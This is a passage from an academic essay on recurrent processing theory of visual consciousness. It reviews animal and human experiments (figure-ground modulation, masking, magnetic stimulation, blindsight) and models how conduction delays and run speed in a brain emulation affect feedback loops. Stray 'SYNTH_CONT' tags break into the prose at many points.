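The same experiments identified part of the local circuit. Figures increased the activity of one class of inhibitory neuron, the VIP cells, and suppressed another, the somatostatin cells. As a result, the pyramidal cells, the cortex's main excitatory neurons, became more active. Silencing the VIP cells reduced the modulation, so at least in mice, part of the extra response to a figure comes from releasing excitatory neurons from inhibition. A model that merged all inhibitory neurons into one population would have to produce the modulation in some other way. In a 2023 follow-up, *Contextual drive of neuronal responses in mouse V1*, mice viewed grey disks on patterned backgrounds. Late activity in V1 was strongest when the disk looked like an object in front of the background rather than a hole in it.

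These results don't fully establish that recurrence is necessary, because silencing V1 at a late stage also cuts off whatever it is still sending to higher areas. A mouse might fail simply because those areas received less information over a shorter time. Kukovska, Wilmes and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulating PV cells at nonsilencing levels during entire stimulus presentation*, give some reason to take this possibility seriously. They mildly stimulated PV cells, another class of inhibitory neuron, while mice discriminated striped patterns of different orientation. Stimulation impaired performance during the late phase of V1 activity and improved it during the early phase. V1 neurons already distinguish orientation in their first response, so late activity seems to help even when a task doesn't require the animal to organise a scene.

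It is also unclear how far the results apply to primates. *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* (2023) reports that mice had great difficulty finding a figure defined by its motion against the background. When forced to do it with natural textures, they memorised them. Humans, macaques and mouse lemurs could find such figures whatever the texture. Running and other movements also strongly affect mouse V1 but hardly affect macaque V1, according to *The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque*. The risk of mistaking effects of movement for effects of perception is therefore greater in mice, which provide the strongest causal evidence.

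The Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience, where the work was done, wrote that blocking the late activity could "render objects invisible" (Medical Xpress, 2021). The mice's behaviour showed only that they could no longer use the figure to guide a response. Whether the figure became invisible to them depends on how detection relates to experience.

### Linton's case for feedforward vision

Linton (2021), in *V1 as an egocentric cognitive map*, rejects the step from detection to experience, and so the claim that experience requires recurrence. He proposes that V1 is the site of visual experience, most likely in layer 4, where feedforward input from the thalamus arrives. Feedback to the other layers then serves cognition, by which he means automatic and often unconscious judgements about what we see. He compares these judgements to reading, since two people looking at a page have the same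 visual experience of the letters even if only one of them can read. He thinks that grouping elements into a surface is likewise something we infer about an experience we already have. On this view, figure-ground modulation is real and may well come from feedback, but it changes how an animal interprets the lines without changing how they look.

Linton's main argument is that failing to detect something does not show that it was absent from experience. Suppose a bright display fills a viewer's whole visual field and grows brighter in steps too small for her to notice. After three steps she has noticed nothing, yet she would have seen the change at once if the display had jumped straight from the first brightness to the fourth. Her experience must therefore have changed along the way, although she could not detect any single change. In Linton's view, this undermines the usual reason for calling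 feedforward activity unconscious.

The argument works for small differences between two visible displays. It does not show that a viewer experiences a masked square, which she would easily detect without the mask. Linton also questions Lamme's claim that a missed change between two pictures is a failure of memory while a missed masked image is a failure of seeing. He replies that only behaviour has been offered to distinguish the two cases, and in both the behaviour is a failure to report. Lamme can point to a difference in the brain, since figure-ground modulation survives inattention and disappears under masking. But this difference supports his distinction only if the modulation is a sign of experience, which is in dispute.

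Another of Linton's reasons, that his account fits the physiology of mice, is weaker. He thinks mice lack counterparts of the higher visual areas that the feedback theories require, but Kirchberger and colleagues found that areas beyond V1 in mice carry figure-ground signals and that silencing those areas weakens the signal in V1.

V1 neurons keep their orientation tuning in anaesthetised animals, which presumably experience nothing. This looks like better evidence against Linton, but he could reply that anaesthesia removes background conditions that experience also requires. Defenders of RPT make the same reply when feedback persists in anaesthetised animals. If Linton may make it too, the anaesthesia experiments do not favour either theory.

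The recordings compare trials on which the monkey picked out the square with trials on which it did not, and they support a connection between late activity and seeing a figure as a figure. But a monkey that misses the square is still awake and presumably sees the lines on the screen. The recordings therefore do not test whether the lines would look like anything if V1 received no feedback, which is where Linton and Lamme disagree. On Linton's account, an emulation without feedback to V1 could still experience the lines and would only fail to judge that some of them form a square, while on Lamme's it would experience neither the lines nor the square.

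## Interrupting recurrence in people: masking, magnetic stimulation and the objections

Unlike monkeys and mice, people can say whether they saw something, so experimenters have tried to stop recurrent processing in human volunteers while leaving the feedforward sweep intact. If RPT is right, the volunteers should then report seeing nothing, although the image should still influence what they do. Drugs are one way to attempt this, as in *A causal role of the NMDA receptor in recurrent processing*, but most of the evidence comes from backward masking and transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS). In backward masking, a second image interferes with the first. In TMS, a magnetic pulse from outside the skull briefly disturbs the cortex.

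### How a second image hides the first

Metacontrast masking uses a small disc and a ring that fits closely around it. People easily see the disc if it flashes alone, but if the ring appears about 50 ms later, they often report only the ring. The disc and the ring stimulate different cells in the retina, and the ring still hides the disc when each appears to a different eye, so they must interfere with each other beyond the retina, most likely in the cortex.

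A ring hardly hides the disc if it appears at the same moment or much later. Tapia and Beck (2014), in *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking*, review the reasons for attributing this pattern to feedback. Activity from the disc reaches V1 after about 60 ms and continues to higher areas, which then send feedback about the disc back to V1. When activity from the ring runs about 50 ms behind, it is too late to interfere with the disc's feedforward activity but early enough to occupy V1 when the feedback arrives. Kozuch describes the mask as disrupting and replacing the loop that the first image had begun to form.

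When a mask covers the same spot as the target, the two images merge in the retina and early cortex, and the masking is strongest when they appear together. Such a mask degrades the feedforward sweep itself, so it is poor evidence about recurrence. A weak mask can mislead by making recurrence seem unnecessary. People often recognise photographs even when a pattern replaces them within 100 ms, and some researchers have concluded that the sweep is enough for seeing. Tapia and Beck reply that simple patterns interfere poorly with the rich signal from a photograph, so some recurrence may survive.

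*Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* gives the objections some support. Volunteers looked for a face in streams of eleven pictures, each lasting 34 or 17 ms, and did better than chance even at the faster rate. The brain signals that distinguished faces from objects peaked at 136 ms when pictures lasted half a second, at 169 ms in the slower stream and at 197 ms in the faster one. A single feedforward sweep should sort pictures equally quickly at every rate, so the delay suggests that recognition needed extra recurrent processing. The earliest signals that distinguished one picture from another also began at different times depending on the rate. Some recurrence may therefore occur from the start of processing, and it may be impossible to stop all of it without also disrupting the feedforward sweep.

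In 2007, Fahrenfort and colleagues recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) while people tried to detect a textured figure followed by a mask. According to Tapia and Beck, three signals marked the figure's presence when people saw it. The first came within 110 ms, the second started at 110 ms at electrodes over the back of the head, and the third occurred between about 200 and 300 ms. When the mask hid the figure, only the first signal remained. The researchers interpreted the two later signals as recurrent, which fits the V1 recordings in monkeys. In a 2012 face study cited by Kozuch, signs of recurrent exchange between IT and earlier areas predicted whether people would see the face. These findings are correlations, so someone who thinks experience arises elsewhere could regard the late signals as a consequence of seeing.

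Masked images still influence behaviour, as RPT predicts. People name a ring's colour faster if a disc they could not see had the same colour. Wiens (2008), in *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement*, describes a version with a white disc whose physical colour was closer to the green ring's than to the blue ring's. The white disc sped up responses to green rings more than to blue rings, yet when people had to name the disc's colour, they mistook white for blue more often than for green. The unseen disc thus affected responses according to its physical colour, not how it looked to people.

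Other models explain masking without feedback from higher areas. In some, neurons that respond to the mask inhibit their neighbours, which are still responding to the target. The intact early response in V1 does not count against such models, because inhibition that arrives with the mask would also leave the first spikes intact. Michel and Doerig, in *A new empirical challenge for local theories of consciousness*, cite several models of this kind and judge that they explain masking at least as well as recurrence does. Kozuch mentions the inhibitory models but sets the issue aside. Masking is therefore consistent with RPT, but also with models that do not rely on feedback.

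### Magnetic pulses over the visual cortex

A single TMS pulse lasts less than a millisecond and, according to *Tickling the brain* (2001), disrupts the region beneath the coil for tens of milliseconds. In the best-known experiments, people briefly see a few letters and receive a pulse over the back of the head. They miss the letters most often when the pulse comes 70 to 100 ms after the display. By 100 ms, the signal has already been in V1 for about 40 ms. A ring best hides a disc at a similar delay, and many researchers think masking and TMS interrupt the same feedback.

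A magnetic pulse 100 to 140 ms after a mask can make the hidden target visible again and suppress the mask. Kozuch attributes this to the pulse stopping recurrent processing of the mask but not of the target. Inhibitory models could explain this too, since a pulse that silenced the response to the mask would also end its inhibition of the target.

In the most influential TMS experiment, reported in *Fast backprojections from the motion to the primary visual area*, Pascual-Leone and Walsh (2001) stimulated V5, the motion area. This makes people see a moving flash of light (a phosphene) although nothing has appeared in front of them. They also applied a pulse to V1, too weak to produce a phosphene itself, at varying intervals before or after the V5 pulse. People saw less motion when the V1 pulse came between 5 and 45 ms after the V5 pulse, with the largest effect at 25 ms. The V1 pulse could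 not have blocked a signal on its way up to V5, because no signal was coming from the retina. Pascual-Leone and Walsh concluded that fast feedback from V5 to V1 is critical for awareness of motion. Jacobs and Sack (2012), in *Behavior in Oblivion*, report that a later experiment found the same with real moving stimuli.

It is less certain that the second pulse acted on V1. *Characterization of Visual Percepts Evoked by Noninvasive Stimulation* notes that experimenters usually place the coil at least 2 cm from the midline, whereas the relevant part of V1 probably lies in a fold on the brain's inner surface. A pulse there more likely reaches V2 and V3. The critical loop might then run between V5 and those areas, which would fit Kozuch's broader formulation in terms of early visual areas.

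A pulse over early visual cortex also interrupts the physical loop, its time course and whatever it does for perception all at once. The V5 experiment therefore supports the wiring, dynamical and functional readings equally and doesn't show which of these an emulation must preserve. It also concerns only what experience requires in a human brain. Fink (2016), in *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"*, warns against defining any particular neural activity as necessary for an experience, because that would rule out conscious machines before anyone had investigated them.

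### Whether late pulses spare the sweep

In experiments with real images, pulses can suppress vision 60 to 140 ms after the image appears. The earliest pulses coincide with the arrival of the signal in V1. Tapia and Beck propose using priming to test whether TMS stops only feedback. An image hidden by a mask still speeds up responses to a matching image, which they attribute to an intact feedforward sweep. If TMS also stopped only feedback, an image hidden by a pulse should do the same. In the few experiments that have tried this, with pulses 60 to 100 ms after the image, priming was weaker or absent. Because the experiments differed in their coils, stimulation strengths and tasks, Tapia and Beck conclude only that the earlier pulses in the window may disturb the sweep and the later ones feedback.

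Evidence for the later part of the window comes from a task in which people judged whether a flashed photograph contained an animal. Pulses over early visual cortex slowed their responses and lowered their visibility ratings from 90 to 210 ms after the photograph. Pulses over the lateral occipital cortex, which responds to the shapes of objects, had these effects only at 150 ms. This order would be expected if a signal went up from the early areas and then came back, although the timing alone does not prove it.

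Allen, Viola and colleagues (2020), in *Causal manipulation of feed-forward and recurrent processing differentially affects measures of consciousness*, tested this division. Fifty volunteers each completed 1,920 trials, half with real stimulation and half with a sham. An arrow appeared in visual noise on half the trials. Volunteers said whether they had seen the arrow, whether they had seen anything, and whether the arrow pointed left or right, guessing if necessary. Every trial with real stimulation included a pulse at 110 ms, when TMS usually suppresses awareness. Most also included a second pulse, either early (30 or 70 ms), to disturb the feedforward sweep, or late (150 or 190 ms), to disturb recurrence.

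On a simple version of Lamme's scheme, the early pulse should mainly impair guesses about arrows that volunteers had not seen, and the late pulse should mainly impair seeing. Early pulses did lower the accuracy of those guesses by about three percentage points more than late ones, but the evidence for this difference was weak and depended on the statistical assumptions. The evidence about seeing was much stronger and went against the scheme. Early pulses lowered detection by about 0.06 more than late ones, where Allen and colleagues measured detection as the rate of correct "yes" answers minus the rate of false alarms. Exploratory analyses suggested that late pulses mainly changed how willing people were to answer "yes". The researchers propose that the sweep is broadly perceptual and that later recurrence may relate to the decision to report.

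Defenders of RPT can reply to the detection result that recurrence needs a sweep to start it, so anything that damages the sweep should also damage experience. The pulse at 110 ms had also disturbed recurrence on every trial with real stimulation, so a late pulse had less left to disturb. The change in willingness to say "yes" is a bigger problem for them, because if interrupting recurrence makes people more cautious about reporting, some "unseen" images in other TMS experiments may have been faintly seen.

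Allen and colleagues also looked for experience without access. Block's favourite example is that people who briefly see about twelve letters can name only three or four, yet can name any one row if a cue indicates it just after the letters disappear. Block predicts that recurrence accompanies this kind of unreported experience. Allen and colleagues therefore counted the trials on which volunteers claimed to see the arrow but got its direction wrong. Early and late pulses affected this measure about equally, which does not support the prediction. The measure is rough, however, because people may claim to have seen an arrow just because they expected one.

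### Vision after damage to V1

People with blindsight can point accurately to a flash in the blind part of their visual field, yet they classify it as a blank when given that option. RPT explains this well, because the usual loops cannot form without V1, but areas such as V5 still receive some information through pathways that bypass it. *Awareness in primary visual cortex* describes a patient known as GY, who had lost almost all of V1 in the left hemisphere. TMS over the visual areas of his intact hemisphere made him see phosphenes, but TMS over the surviving areas on the damaged side did not. Kozuch adds that people who lose their sight through V1 damage rarely have the phosphenes and hallucinations that other blind people often still have.

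Damage to V1 does not isolate recurrence, though, because most of the feedforward sweep also enters the cortex through V1. GY's failure to see phosphenes avoids this problem, since the pulses activated the higher areas directly. But SL, another patient with no V1 on one side, did see phosphenes when researchers stimulated her parietal cortex on that side. *The Glamor of Old-Style Single-Case Studies in the Neuroimaging Era* reports that she rated them much as people with healthy brains do, and feedback to V1 cannot explain them because she has no V1 there. Some patients with V1 damage also report seeing fast motion in their blind field. Cases like these led Kozuch to drop the location from his main thesis.

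Blindsight might also be degraded experience that patients hesitate to call seeing. Wiens notes that few patients report no experience at all. Two people with the same experience can answer a yes-or-no question differently because they require different amounts of evidence to say "yes".

### Features that the brain keeps without reported experience

Experiments with masks, pulses and lesions can show that experience needs recurrence. RPT also claims that recurrence is enough, given background conditions. Michel and Doerig challenge this claim with experiments in which a later event determines what people see. If a red disc appears for 20 ms and a green disc replaces it, people report a single yellow disc, so the visual system must have kept the red until the green arrived. RPT can handle this because the interval is short, and recurrence, which most estimates place between 100 and 150 ms,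 might only begin once the colours have merged.

Some intervals are much longer. In one experiment, people watched a stream of vertical bars that seemed to move. If the lower half of the first bar was shifted slightly sideways, they saw the shift travel along the whole stream and reported its direction correctly about 75% of the time. If a later bar had the opposite shift, they saw only the average of the two, and their accuracy fell to chance. This happened at intervals of up to 290 ms in every observer and up to 450 ms in half of them, even when they knew where the shifts were and tried to see them separately. Michel and Doerig conclude that the brain represents the first shift for hundreds of milliseconds, long enough for local recurrence, without any experience of it.

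One reply is that the observers experienced each shift but could not access the experience. Michel and Doerig think the implications of this reply are unacceptable. If attentive, forewarned observers who were trying hard could be wrong about what they experienced, so could a person who denies seeing a masked disc, and masking would no longer be evidence that experience disappears along with recurrence. Kozuch's conditions of stability and actionability avoid the problem, because a shift that the next one can absorb may not meet them. His amendment is plausible, but it implies that local recurrence alone is not sufficient. A defender of recurrent processing theory might also doubt that the first shift goes through the relevant loops during the delay, because these experiments measured people's answers and not their recurrent activity.

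Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues (2026), in *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word*, challenge the theory by looking for experience without sensory loops. They flashed a French word for 12 to 48 ms between strings of symbols that masked it. About 215 ms after the word disappeared, people heard another word, which was either related to it in meaning (as "porcupine" is to "hedgehog") or unrelated. After a related word, people were better at detecting and identifying the written word, but they could not report whether it was in capitals or where on the screen it had been. Lamme's supporters could explain earlier experiments, which used late cues to faint stimuli, by saying that the cue merely let the sensory loops start late. Masking was meant to rule this out by destroying the sensory trace before the cue.

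The result fits workspace theory, on which the cue revives an unconscious trace of the word's meaning and gives it a second chance at broadcast. But someone who hears "porcupine" might just guess "hedgehog", so the researchers ran two further sets of experiments, with 72 new participants, to control for this possibility. Even if guessing played no part, RPT has a fairly natural answer, which is that people came to know that a particular word had appeared without ever seeing it. Kozuch's formulation covers only lower-level content such as shape and colour, the content that people could not report. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that all conscious perception depends on early visual loops than against RPT as a theory of how things look.

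### Unreported experience or unconscious processing

Whether local recurrence suffices for experience depends largely on how we classify images that get recurrent processing but no attention. In the attentional blink, people search a rapid stream of pictures for two targets and often miss the second if it follows the first by 200 or 300 ms. In 2017, Fahrenfort and colleagues used this effect with a Kanizsa figure, in which notched discs create the illusion of a triangle. They could detect the brain's response to the illusory surface with EEG during the blink, but not when a mask hid the figure. This suggested that local recurrence survives inattention but not masking.

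Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms*, point out that this comparison was flawed because the masks had also harmed performance far more than the blink. When the 2017 team used weaker masks in a separate experiment, some signs of local recurrence returned. Noorman and colleagues therefore adjusted the masks until 30 volunteers detected the triangle equally well in both conditions and were equally good at judging their own accuracy. An early EEG signal for simple contrast, at 75 to 95 ms, remained largely intact in both. The signal for the illusory triangle, at 200 to 250 ms, was weaker in both conditions than in ordinary viewing, but masking weakened it more. A later signal, at 375 to 475 ms, was equally weak in both and closely tracked performance.

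Inattention and masking thus have different effects on activity in the visual cortex even when behaviour is the same. This is good evidence for the stages that RPT and workspace theory share, but Lamme and Dehaene interpret the signal that survives inattention differently. Lamme thinks people who miss the triangle during the blink may still experience it. Dehaene calls such processing preconscious, meaning that it is strong enough to become conscious if attention reaches it but is not experienced until then. People's reports cannot show which view is right, because on both views they would say that they saw no triangle.

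Lamme proposes to settle the matter by using recurrent processing itself as the measure of experience. Wiens observes that this makes the theory hard to validate, since even a complete failure to report or distinguish a stimulus would no longer show that experience was absent. Jacobs and Sack note that if recurrent processing defines awareness, any person or thing that has it is conscious. Tapia and Beck reject this, citing cases in which the visual system keeps combining features for hundreds of milliseconds although people never see them.

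Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues, in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, suggest a compromise. They treat phenomenal content and access as two necessary conditions for consciousness, whereas Block treated them as two kinds of it. RPT may then correctly describe how a representation becomes organised so that it can be experienced, but recurrence that cannot influence anything else in the system would remain unconscious. They support this with "no-report" experiments, in which people watch stimuli without having to respond. Removing the report greatly reduces frontal activity, as Lamme would expect, but in most of these experiments some frontal regions still track what people perceive. This counts against the claim that sensory activity suffices for consciousness but doesn't refute it, because the remaining frontal activity could be a result of the experience.

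Researchers have also tried adversarial tests, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and what each theory predicts. Tests published in 2025 compared workspace theory with integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a system's cause-and-effect structure. Integrated information theory predicted that activity in posterior sensory areas would last as long as the stimulus, and workspace theory predicted brief bursts of frontal and parietal activity whenever the content of experience changed. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues report some support for both predictions, although the bursts mostly occurred when a stimulus appeared, not when it disappeared.

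RPT was not one of the theories under test, and it is compatible with either result. Lasting posterior activity fits RPT, which places experience in sensory cortex, but continued input from the eyes could sustain that activity without feedback. Lamme can attribute the frontal bursts to access. A direct test of RPT against workspace theory would need a stimulus that produces local recurrence without a broadcast, as may happen in the attentional blink. Its designers would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a sign that someone experienced the stimulus, and supporters of the two theories do not agree on such a sign even for healthy adults who can describe what they see.

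## Conduction delays and the speed at which an emulation runs

Much of the evidence for RPT depends on intervals of tens of milliseconds, such as the gap between a disc and the ring that hides it. Two choices in building an emulation affect such intervals, namely whether to include the time that signals take to travel between neurons and how fast to run the model relative to a living brain. A computer may well need two seconds to calculate what the cortex does in a tenth of a second.

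### How fast cortical axons carry signals

Spikes travel from neuron to neuron along fibres called axons. In 2001 Pascal Girard, Jean-Michel Hupé and Jean Bullier measured how fast they travel by passing brief electric currents through one point in a monkey's visual cortex and timing the spikes at another. Axons between V1 and V2 conducted spikes at around 3 metres per second (m/s) in both directions. The median for horizontal axons within V1 was only 0.33 m/s.

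At 3 m/s, a signal takes 1 or 2 ms to travel between V1 and V2. Bullier (2001), in *Integrated model of visual processing*, adds that signals from V1 reach V5 in about the same time, although V5 is further away, and he describes the visual cortex as "temporally compact". When he and his colleagues cooled V5, the lower areas' responses to a moving bar were already significantly weaker in their first 10 ms, which is consistent with these short delays.

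The median one-way delay between V1 and V2 was about 1.25 ms, so a round trip along the axons takes about 2.5 ms. This is much less than the minimum of about 10 ms that feedback needs to affect the next lower area. Most of the difference is probably the time that receiving neurons need to add up their inputs before they fire. A model with realistic loop times therefore has to reproduce both the axonal delay and the time that neurons at each end take to respond.

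The role of horizontal axons is more disputed. Bullier argued that they are too slow and too short to combine information from distant parts of an image. They extend at most about 6 mm, which near the centre of gaze covers only about 0.6 degrees of the visual field, and the eyes rest on one spot for only about 200 ms. He concluded that feedback must combine this information instead.

Li (2025), in *Conduction velocity of intracortical axons in monkey primary visual cortex*, reanalysed the original 156 recordings from V1 and found that conduction speed increased with distance. The median does not show this trend because most of the electrode pairs were less than 2 mm apart. The average speed was 1.4 m/s at about 3 mm and 3.4 m/s beyond 5 mm, as fast as the axons between areas. Travel time did not rise with distance and, if anything, fell slightly. Only three recordings came from distances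 beyond 5 mm, so the top speed is uncertain, but the trend remains without them. If Li is right, horizontal axons could deliver information from the surroundings of a receptive field quickly enough to explain effects that neuroscientists usually credit to feedback. The slowness of a signal in V1 would then not indicate which connections carried it.

Conduction speeds differ between species. *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation* estimates that signals in mice travel from the touch area to the motor area at just 0.14 m/s. The motor area still lagged by only 10 ms because the two areas are so close together. An emulation should therefore copy the delays of the brain it is based on, since a speed borrowed from another species could give the wrong delays.

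Correct delays alone are unlikely to be enough for experience. According to *Efficient communication dynamics on macro-connectome, and the propagation speed*, signals spread through the cortex at 1.0 to 1.5 m/s, with no significant difference in speed across three levels of consciousness or arousal.

### A loop between two areas

The smallest model that has feedback contains two areas. Siu, Balsor and colleagues (2021), in *A direct interareal feedback-to-feedforward circuit in primate visual cortex*, traced such a loop in macaques. V1 neurons that project to V2 receive direct input from V2 neurons, but not from the other areas that send feedback to V1. A rate model of a loop like this needs two equations:

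$$T\,\frac{dr_1}{dt} = -r_1 + I + w_{fb}\,r_2(t-d_{fb})$$

$$T\,\frac{dr_2}{dt} = -r_2 + w_{ff}\,r_1(t-d_{ff})$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the firing rates of the lower and higher areas, and $I$ is the input from the eyes. The weights $w_{ff}$ and $w_{fb}$ are the strengths of the feedforward and feedback connections, and $d_{ff}$ and $d_{fb}$ are their delays. The time constant $T$ determines how quickly a rate approaches the value set by its inputs. With a constant input, the rate covers about 63% of the distance to that value in one $T$.

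Suppose an image appears and stays on, and that $w_{ff}w_{fb} = 0.5$. Once the rates have stopped changing, the current and older values of $r_2$ are the same, so it doesn't matter which one area 1 receives. Then $r_2 = w_{ff}r_1$ and $r_1 = I + 0.5\,r_1$, which gives $r_1 = 2I$. The feedback doubles the response of the lower area, regardless of the delays.

Conduction delays still affect how the response reaches its final rate. The input alone contributes $I$, the first trip round the loop adds $I/2$, the next adds $I/4$, and so on, for a total of $2I$. A delay postpones each contribution without changing its size.

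The table gives the results for $T = 10$ ms and three round-trip delays. The 2.5 ms delay is that of the V1–V2 axons, and 24 ms is a value modellers use as a single number for everything that happens between two areas.

| Round-trip delay | Time for $r_1$ to reach 90% of $2I$ | Strength at which inhibitory feedback causes lasting oscillation | Frequency of that oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 ms | No strength is enough | None |
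| 2.5 ms | 80 ms | 8.7 | 44 Hz |
| 24 ms | 138 ms | 1.6 | 12 Hz |

The longest delay produces something like Lamme's two phases. Area 1 receives no feedback for the first 24 ms, and by then its rate has reached 91% of $I$, nearly all that the input alone can produce. Feedback then raises the rate further. With a delay of 2.5 ms, feedback starts when the rate is only 22% of $I$, so most of the initial rise already includes some feedback. With no delay, the model is never purely feedforward.

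The last two columns concern a different version of the loop. Excitatory feedback with a total strength of 0.5 cannot make the rates oscillate, however long the delays, because every trip round the loop only adds to $r_1$. If $w_{fb}$ is negative, area 2 suppresses area 1. The suppression arrives late, when area 1 has already overshot, and it continues after area 1 has dropped, so the rate swings up and down. Weak loops settle after a few swings. In a strong enough loop the swings persist, and the table shows how strong the loop has to be, measured by the size of $w_{ff}w_{fb}$. (In these linear equations the swings above that strength would grow for ever. Real firing rates have a ceiling.)

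Alamia and VanRullen (2019), in *Alpha oscillations and traveling waves*, used an inhibitory loop of this sort to explain the alpha rhythm, the brain's most prominent oscillation (8 to 12 Hz). In their model, the higher area predicts the lower area's activity, and the lower area passes on only what the prediction missed. With a 12 ms delay in each direction and a 17 ms time constant, the model's response to a flickering light echoed at about 10 Hz, as it does in people's EEG. A simplified version of their equations gives a period of eight times the one-way delay, and the oscillation is clearest when the time constant is about 1.27 times that delay.

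They assumed a delay about ten times longer than signals take to travel along the axons between V1 and V2, so it must also include the time for synaptic transmission and local processing. They concede that the match with EEG could be a coincidence.

### Setting the delays to zero or making them all equal

Setting every conduction delay to zero preserves the feedback loop and its final response, but it removes the separate feedforward phase and an inhibitory loop's ability to sustain an oscillation. The perceptual function may remain. In the model in *Feedback Enhances Feedforward Figure-Ground Segmentation by Changing Firing Mode*, feedback reaches the lower layer almost immediately and still helps to separate a figure from its background.

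Giving every connection the same delay is a milder simplification. *A hierarchical multiscale model of forward and backward alpha-band traveling waves* (Schwenk and Alamia, 2025) models three areas with separate groups of cortical layers, and uses a delay of 12 ms for every connection between areas. In people, waves of alpha activity tend to travel from the front of the head to the back at rest, and in the opposite direction during visual stimulation. The model's waves switched direction in the same way. The resting waves depend on the delay, because each area follows the one above it by a fixed interval, but the waves do not require different delays for different pairs of areas.

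In Li's V1 results, none of the recorded travel times along horizontal connections exceeded 10 ms at any distance, and the three longest connections averaged 1.6 ms. Modellers aiming for realism often calculate each horizontal delay as distance divided by 0.33 m/s, which gives 15 ms for 5 mm. A single short delay for all horizontal connections could be more accurate than a delay that grows with distance.

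Uniform delays do more harm when they remove differences that the brain relies on. Bullier proposed that magnocellular signals arrive early enough for the fast areas to send back a rough analysis of the scene before the details come in. A model that delivered magnocellular and parvocellular signals at the same time would lose that order.

The simulation's time step can also distort delays. A program calculates the model's state at intervals, so with a step of 1 ms it has to round a delay of 1.25 ms to 1 or 2 ms. Linssen and Koene warn that steps that are too long can make neurons fire in synchrony when they otherwise would not. This matters for RPT in particular because Kozuch suggests that the stability his formulation requires might consist in synchronous firing. A simulation could then appear to meet a condition for experience merely because its steps were too long.

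On the wiring reading of RPT, signal timing hardly matters to experience, because the loops exist however quickly signals travel around them. The functional reading gives a reason to care about delays only if the emulation needs them to group features or separate figures from backgrounds, and the models with near-instant feedback suggest that it may not.

The dynamical reading gives a stronger reason, since it requires loops with the right time course, but it does not require an exact delay. Re-entry requires feedback to arrive while the original activity persists, which sets an upper limit on the delay. In the two-area model, $r_1$ falls to 9% of its value within 24 ms after a brief image disappears. If the modeller made the round trip 100 ms, almost nothing of the original activity would remain when the feedback arrived. The case for a lower limit is weaker. RPT treats the feedforward phase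 as unconscious, so it would be strange if experience required a period of feedforward activity alone.

Kozuch also allows that recurrence may have to last for some minimum time. Short delays don't prevent this, because the loop keeps running for as long as the image stays on.

### Distance and time in Lamme's account

Lamme has asked whether experience has to do with distance, time or both. He notes that a V1 neuron can signal whether its receptive field lies on the figure or the background only if information travels about 20 mm across the visual cortex. Some illusions also seem to depend on distant parts of an image, yet the brain produces their neural correlates early, apparently with fixed feedforward connections. Distance in the visual field is therefore a poor guide to distance in the brain. Lamme suggests that conscious representations depend on recurrent processing that extends over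 enough space and time, but he does not specify how much is enough.

Nathan Faivre and Christof Koch found that people combine moving stimuli they cannot see over intervals of 100 ms, but not over 400 ms or longer. Among patients with severe brain damage, the amount of information shared between EEG signals 10 cm or more apart distinguished those who were minimally conscious from those in a vegetative state, largely regardless of where in the brain the sharing took place.

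The physical distances between brain areas are hard to carry over to an emulation. Two areas 10 cm apart in the head may be stored in neighbouring memory cells on one chip, or on machines at opposite ends of a building. If a physical separation of 10 cm mattered in itself, an emulator could meet the requirement by moving a memory module, which few defenders of RPT would accept.

The 20 mm distance that Lamme mentions also accounts for little of the delay. A signal travelling at 3 m/s covers it in about 7 ms, whereas V1 neurons take about 80 ms after they first distinguish the lines to respond to the square as a whole. At 0.33 m/s the signal would take 61 ms, which is closer, but a horizontal axon does not extend that far. Most of the delay must come from successive steps of processing, as signals pass between neurons that each need time to respond. Lamme mentions these steps too, and they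 are the part of his proposal that a computer model can preserve. "Extended" would then mean that many neurons influence one another over many steps, with delays and time constants in the right proportion.

### Running the whole loop more slowly

An emulation with correct delays in model time can still run at any speed. Linssen and Koene write that, given enough computing power, an operator could change its speed "almost trivially", and they cite the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a book about a society of fast and slow emulations.

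Suppose the loop runs $k$ times more slowly. Write $R_1(t)$ for the rate of area 1 in the slowed version, so that $R_1(t) = r_1(t/k)$, and define $R_2$ in the same way. Substituting these into the first equation gives

$$kT\,\frac{dR_1}{dt} = -R_1 + I(t/k) + w_{fb}\,R_2(t-k\,d_{fb})$$

and the second equation changes in the same way. This is the original loop with its time constant and delays multiplied by $k$, and with an input that also unfolds $k$ times more slowly. The weights are the same. Every combination of rates that the original loop passes through occurs in the slowed loop, in the same order, and only the dates differ.

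When the emulation runs at one twentieth of real time, $k$ is 20. The 10 ms time constant becomes 200 ms on the laboratory clock, and each 12 ms delay becomes 240 ms. The response that took 138 ms to reach 90% of its final value now takes about 2.8 seconds. An exchange between V1 and V4 that lasts 100 ms in a brain takes 2 seconds. In model time the exchange still lasts 100 ms, and the re-entrant signals overlap just as much with the activity they meet.

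A conventional computer achieves this without any new settings. The program calculates the steps in order, and a slower machine takes longer over each step but produces identical numbers. The multiplication by $k$ matters in practice for analogue hardware, whose circuits have physical time constants of their own, so an engineer has to lengthen or shorten all the timings together.

In a full emulation, "everything" includes how long receptors stay open, how fast synapses strengthen, and the slow rise and fall of arousal that RPT counts among its background conditions.

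### Changing only part of the timing

The argument fails if only some of the times change. Suppose an engineer slows the neurons by a factor of 20 but leaves the signals between areas as fast as before, so that $T$ is 200 ms and the round trip is still 24 ms. The delay is now small relative to the time constant, and the strength of inhibitory feedback needed for a lasting oscillation rises from 1.6 to about 17. Feedback with a strength of 2, which used to cause a lasting oscillation at 12 Hz, can no longer do so.

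The opposite mistake, lengthening the delays without slowing the neurons, is worse for re-entry. If the neurons keep their 10 ms time constant and the round trip grows to 480 ms, the activity evoked by a picture flashed for 50 ms dies out before the feedback arrives.

A thought experiment by the neuroscientist Dean Buonomano faces this problem. In the interview *Dean Buonomano explores the concept of time in neuroscience and physics* (Middlebrooks, 2025), he imagines one half of a person's brain on Earth and the other on Neptune, connected by beams of light instead of fibres. He proposes matching the delays within each half to the delays between the halves, and says that by most accounts the person would still be conscious.

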